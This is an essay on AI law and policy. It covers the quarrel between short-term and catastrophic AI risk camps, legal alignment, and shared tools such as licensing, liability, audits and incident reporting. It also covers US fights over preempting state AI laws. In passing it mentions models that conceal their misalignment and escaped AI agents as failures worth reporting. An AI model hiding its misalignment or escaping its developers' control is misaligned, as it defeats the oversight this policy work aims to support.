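Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggested in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that the two sides borrow companies' risk-management methods. Henrik Skaug Sætra works in a computer science faculty in Norway, and John Danaher teaches law in Galway, Ireland. They were responding to the 2023 statement on extinction and its critics, including Calo, not to legal scholarship or its funders.

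Risk managers often chart each danger by its likelihood and impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate extinction by runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact. They rate bias as extremely likely but lower in overall impact, and the environmental damage from data centres as likely but modest compared with damage from an industry such as construction. Managers also consider how much they could improve their control of each risk. They then tolerate the risk, reduce it, transfer it to somebody else or stop the activity that causes it.

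In one example, a chemical company may face toxic spills this year and the eventual collapse of a business that depends on burning carbon. A competent board deals with both, in proportion to each risk. A government could likewise check its public services for biased software now while preparing for the risk of gradually losing control of water and power networks that rely on AI.

On this approach, Calo could argue that his opponents give too much weight to extinction and too little to bias, and they could respond. The two sides might agree that the risk of extinction exists but is tolerable, or they might find that regulators have enough time to address both extinction and bias.

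The chart doesn't include the probabilities, which are much of what the two sides disagree about. Two officials could both mark extinction as unlikely, have very different figures in mind, and then disagree about every budget that followed. The question about control may be more useful, because it covers McGinnis's doubts about regulators and because people with very different fears could still agree that a particular test is cheap and likely to work.

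Sætra and Danaher also recognise that some critics, who see choosing which risks to measure as already a political act, would refuse to take part. Emily Bender has said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres link longtermism to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher see only a slim chance of a truce with these critics, perhaps over algorithm audits and bans on military AI, an idea they take from the researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas.

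In AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks. They object to multiplying a small probability by an almost infinite number of future lives, because the result outweighs any right a living person has. They argue that the two perspectives will remain "structurally at odds" until longtermists give up this method.

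The objection about future people is fair against strong longtermism, but it mostly doesn't apply to legal work that counts only people alive now. The critics' point about rights applies more widely. A pandemic is worse than a biased hiring decision, but a woman who lost a job because of her sex has a claim against the employer however bad the pandemic would be. Even on rights, the two sides are closer than they sound. AlgorithmWatch develops its own systematic assessments of risks to fundamental rights, and Müller and Spielkamp are willing to borrow quantitative methods that leave room for such rights.

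### Designing AI to obey the law

Other scholars have looked for a remedy that doesn't require ranking the risks. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose that developers design AI systems to follow legal rules and use legal methods. An AI agent advertising a product would avoid fraud, for example, and a medical system would respect the law on informed consent and discrimination. Each system would behave as the law requires of a human in the same job, even if the law doesn't yet apply to AI.

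Rules can't cover every case, so the authors also want to adapt lawyers' methods of interpreting them. A developer may tell a model to "uphold fairness" and give it a few short examples, whereas a judge with an equally vague rule can consult precedents and established principles for reading statutes. Finally, the authors would copy some of the law's structures. An employee who doesn't understand an instruction must sometimes ask what it means, and can't always pass the work to someone else. An AI agent that divides its work among other agents needs similar rules.

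Both sides like the idea that companies would no longer be the only source of rules for AI models. Developers write most of the principles that guide their models, with little public input, while legislatures and courts are at least meant to explain themselves and answer to the public. This accountability appeals both to people who worry about corporate power and to people who worry about uncontrolled agents. Kolt and colleagues list biased outputs and leaks of private information as failures alongside help with bioweapons and models that conceal their misalignment.

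The 17 authors include people from both sides and some from neither. Kolt and Cullen O'Keefe of LawAI are known for their work on large-scale risks. Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped write the Stanford critique of AI licensing. Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote Laura Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, which the new paper cites on bias. Kasirzadeh has also written about existential risk, so her work spans both sides. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, best known for his work on internet law, is harder to place. Their collaboration is encouraging, although a research programme is easier to agree on than legislation.

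Proponents of legal alignment describe it as a minimum standard that leaves several problems open. An agent may work for a user in one country, run on servers in another and harm someone in a third, so somebody has to decide which country's law it should follow. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. The proponents don't want legal alignment to replace regulation, and they think tort liability still has "a critical function".

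Harms that a system can't detect in its own behaviour pose a further difficulty. A hiring program could obey an instruction to ignore applicants' sex and still rank women lower by relying on something that differs between men and women, such as gaps in employment. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, and the discrimination would appear only when someone compared thousands of them.

### Four tools with support on both sides

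Liability and audits are two ways to make somebody do that comparison. Each of the four tools below has support from at least one critic and one scholar of catastrophic risk.

| Tool | Critic | Scholar of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Kaminski lists conditional licensing among the tools lawmakers have neglected | Arbel, Tokson and Lin want approval before companies develop AI systems or apply them in new contexts |
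| Liability | Kaminski puts it on the same list | Weil wants strict liability and larger punitive damages |
| Independent audits | Guha and colleagues want officials to look for ways to oversee outside auditors | Kolt wants more automated auditing, so that it keeps up as AI spreads |
| Incident reporting | Guha and colleagues want companies to report harmful incidents | Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants mandatory reports and powers to investigate |

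None of these critics attacks LawAI, and Guha and colleagues are sceptical of licensing. Kaminski describes her article as largely diagnostic, so her support for licensing and liability goes no further than suggesting that lawmakers consider them.

Two scholars who both support licensing may not want the same agency, because people can use the same word for different things. A licence could be a promise to the public that officials have examined a product, or a way for officials to keep most companies out of a dangerous business. Kaminski identifies at least four models of risk regulation, and attributes some conflicts over AI law to regulators using one model while other people ask for another.

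Incident reporting has the firmest support of the four. Companies can report what went wrong before anyone agrees on which harms matter most, and the reports would provide some of the evidence missing from arguments about whether harms are speculative. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for mandatory incident reporting, along with AI liability rules.

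### One audit law for two dangers

Suppose a warehouse company uses a small program to rank job applicants, and the program is biased against women. Meanwhile, an AI developer is about to release a frontier model that might help someone carry out a biological attack. A single law could impose several of the same duties on both companies:

- Hire an auditor who has no financial stake in the result.
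- Give the auditor access to the system, its records and the company's earlier tests.
- Repeat the audit after any major change to the system.
- Fix serious faults, or stop using or offering the system until somebody has fixed them.
- Protect employees who tell the auditor or the government about a problem.

These duties are meant to make the audit trustworthy, so they apply whatever the danger. They are also the part of the law that campaigners on both sides could most easily draft together.

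The tests would have little in common. The hiring auditor would compare how often the program recommends men and women. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications apply, and the program recommends 200 of the men and 120 of the women, the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that American employment regulators adopted in 1978, anything below 80 percent is a warning sign. The auditor would need data from this particular employer, because the same program might recommend men and women at similar rates for another employer, such as a hospital.

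For the frontier model, the auditor would need biologists. They could give beginners a set of laboratory planning tasks and let half of them use the model and half use only a search engine. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether the model had added anything to what beginners could already find online. Timing also matters more here, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded copies. An employer can switch off a biased program, though the women it has already rejected may have lost their chance.

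A law that identifies dangerous systems by training compute would cover the frontier model and miss the hiring program. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, applies only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A common way to estimate the total is:

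Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. If the hiring program has 100 million parameters and its training data contained 10 billion tokens, training it took about 6 × 10^18 operations. The bill's threshold is almost 17 million times higher.

Lowering the compute threshold far enough to cover the hiring program would also cover a huge number of harmless models, including students' projects. Training compute is a rough guide to what a general-purpose model might be able to do, but it doesn't show whether an employer lets a program choose whom to interview. It is also an imperfect guide to biological or chemical danger. The drug-discovery model in Kolt's chemical weapons example was a specialised system that would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold too.

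Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state has since replaced, applied instead to AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Mekelburg (2026) explains in *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* that it would have required employers to give notices, and both developers and users of such tools to carry out bias assessments and monitoring. It would have covered the warehouse's program, however small, but it would have been the wrong law for a general chatbot whose main danger was its knowledge of pathogens.

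A law that covers both biological risk and hiring discrimination needs two triggers, one based on a model's training compute or tested abilities and another based on its use in important decisions. The second would be needed even if a warehouse's hiring program ran on a frontier model, because an audit of that model for biological risk wouldn't show how the program ranked women.

### The fight over state AI laws

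The two sides have more often worked together to stop laws than to draft them. In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban's wording, as given in Lawfare, covered both AI models and "automated decision systems", so it threatened protections against biased hiring as well as rules for frontier developers. Civil rights and consumer groups objected in a letter to Congress, the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), while LawAI based its objections on the Senate's budget rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

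Some of the law professors involved also testified separately. Neil Richards, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis and writes mostly about privacy and free expression, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that preemption would be a "grievous and avoidable error" (Richards 2025, *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*). He drew on research with the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the lecturer Ryan Durrie, but said that the opinions were his own. His examples of AI's dangers ranged from chatbots that may have encouraged young people to kill themselves to the possible creation of biological weapons, and he didn't treat one kind of danger as a distraction from the other.

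Richards argued that nobody can yet define AI well enough for one broad federal law, and that Congress could still legislate once it had learned from the states. He credited state law with early protections such as data breach notices, and pointed out that Silicon Valley had grown rich while these laws were in force. That shows the laws didn't ruin the industry, though it is weaker evidence that they helped.

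He also quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's idea that a state can experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". The idea applies better to hiring rules than to frontier models. If a state's hiring rules fail to stop bias, most of the victims will live in that state, but if its rules for frontier models fail to stop the release of a model that helps terrorists, people everywhere are in danger. That is a reason to want a federal law on catastrophic risk, but not to cancel the state laws before a federal one exists.

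Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute appeared at the same hearing, according to the House Judiciary Committee's record. Frazier also submitted testimony to the committee, about the limits on a state's power outside its borders. The two sides on preemption are therefore not the same as the two sides on existential risk. Richards, a privacy scholar, was closer to LawAI than Frazier was.

None of the main letters to Congress was a joint statement by law professors. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower advocates supported a federal bill to protect people who report problems at AI companies but said they wouldn't accept preemption in exchange. The next month, other organisations asked Congress to preempt some state AI laws temporarily, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*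 (2026). According to TIME, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and three leading AI researchers signed a letter supporting California's SB 1047 in August 2024, but it wasn't about preemption.

After another attempt in Congress failed, President Trump tried to act alone. On 11 December 2025, he signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had already analysed the legal problems with a leaked draft, and wrote in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that his analysis still applied because the final order was virtually identical in substance. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) made the broader constitutional point that a president can't preempt state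 law by executive order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, agreed.

Pressure on the states had some effect even though Congress did not preempt state law. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law, and the Justice Department joined the suit. HR Dive (2026) reports that a judge then paused enforcement at the parties' joint request. In May, before any court had ruled on the suit, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on notices, and people worried about present harms lost much of their best state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

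In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a shorter freeze in a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze in a House draft called the Great American AI Act, apparently the same proposal. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican. His own bill on frontier AI had died after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

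The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still have regulated companies that use AI, including employers, so the bill would have left room for a state law on biased hiring while threatening rules like those in California's SB 53. A campaigner against discrimination might have accepted the bill much more readily than someone worried about bioterrorism.

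The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one and add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan had not released the full text.

At a panel in Washington that day, Fiefia suggested a different division, in which states would keep their authority over subjects such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety while the federal government handled catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Either position could suit both LawAI and EPIC. Their alliance would be harder to maintain if a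 federal bill set strict rules for frontier models but cancelled state laws on hiring, or did the reverse.

### Disputes inside the shared tools

If Congress wanted to license AI, it would still have to decide who needs a licence. In the earlier example, that could be the warehouse, the frontier developer or both. Kaminski's criticism of facial recognition suggests that officials should be able to refuse a use even when the software works well. She also complains that risk regulation gives the public and affected groups too few ways to take part. A hearing on hiring software could easily correct that, but a hearing on pathogens might have to rely on evidence that officials can't safely publish. In both cases, Guha and colleagues would worry that established companies would shape the licensing test.

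The two sides disagree about the purpose of liability. Kaminski values lawsuits partly because they compensate victims, while Weil's punitive damages would go mainly to people whose injuries are closely connected to a much larger danger. The injury to a woman rejected by the hiring program has almost no such connection, so under his formula she would get little or nothing beyond ordinary compensation. She might not know she had a claim. If the program had recommended women at the same rate as men, 80 more women would have got through, but nobody can identify them.

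The main dispute over audits is likely to be about secrecy. Rejected applicants need the results of a hiring audit to sue, whereas a full account of how a model helped beginners plan an attack could help the next attacker. For the frontier model, a sensible compromise would be to publish a summary and give the details to a regulator, but a company with a biased hiring program would probably ask for the same treatment. The two sides could also disagree about whether passing an audit should protect a company from lawsuits. Weil would object to such protection because he doesn't want new statutes to displace tort claims, and so would anyone who shares Kaminski's view of what lawsuits can uncover.

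Incident reporting has the fewest opponents, but a law still has to define an incident. Arnold had in mind escaped AI agents, which a developer can recognise and report within days; Fiefia's Utah bill would have allowed 15 days. Discrimination is harder to recognise, because a warehouse's hiring algorithm might unfairly reject women for two years before anyone compared the figures, and no single rejection would seem worth reporting. A definition limited to deaths and large losses would leave those women out of the records, but if it covered every complaint about an algorithm, officials would need a way to pick out reports of escaped agents.
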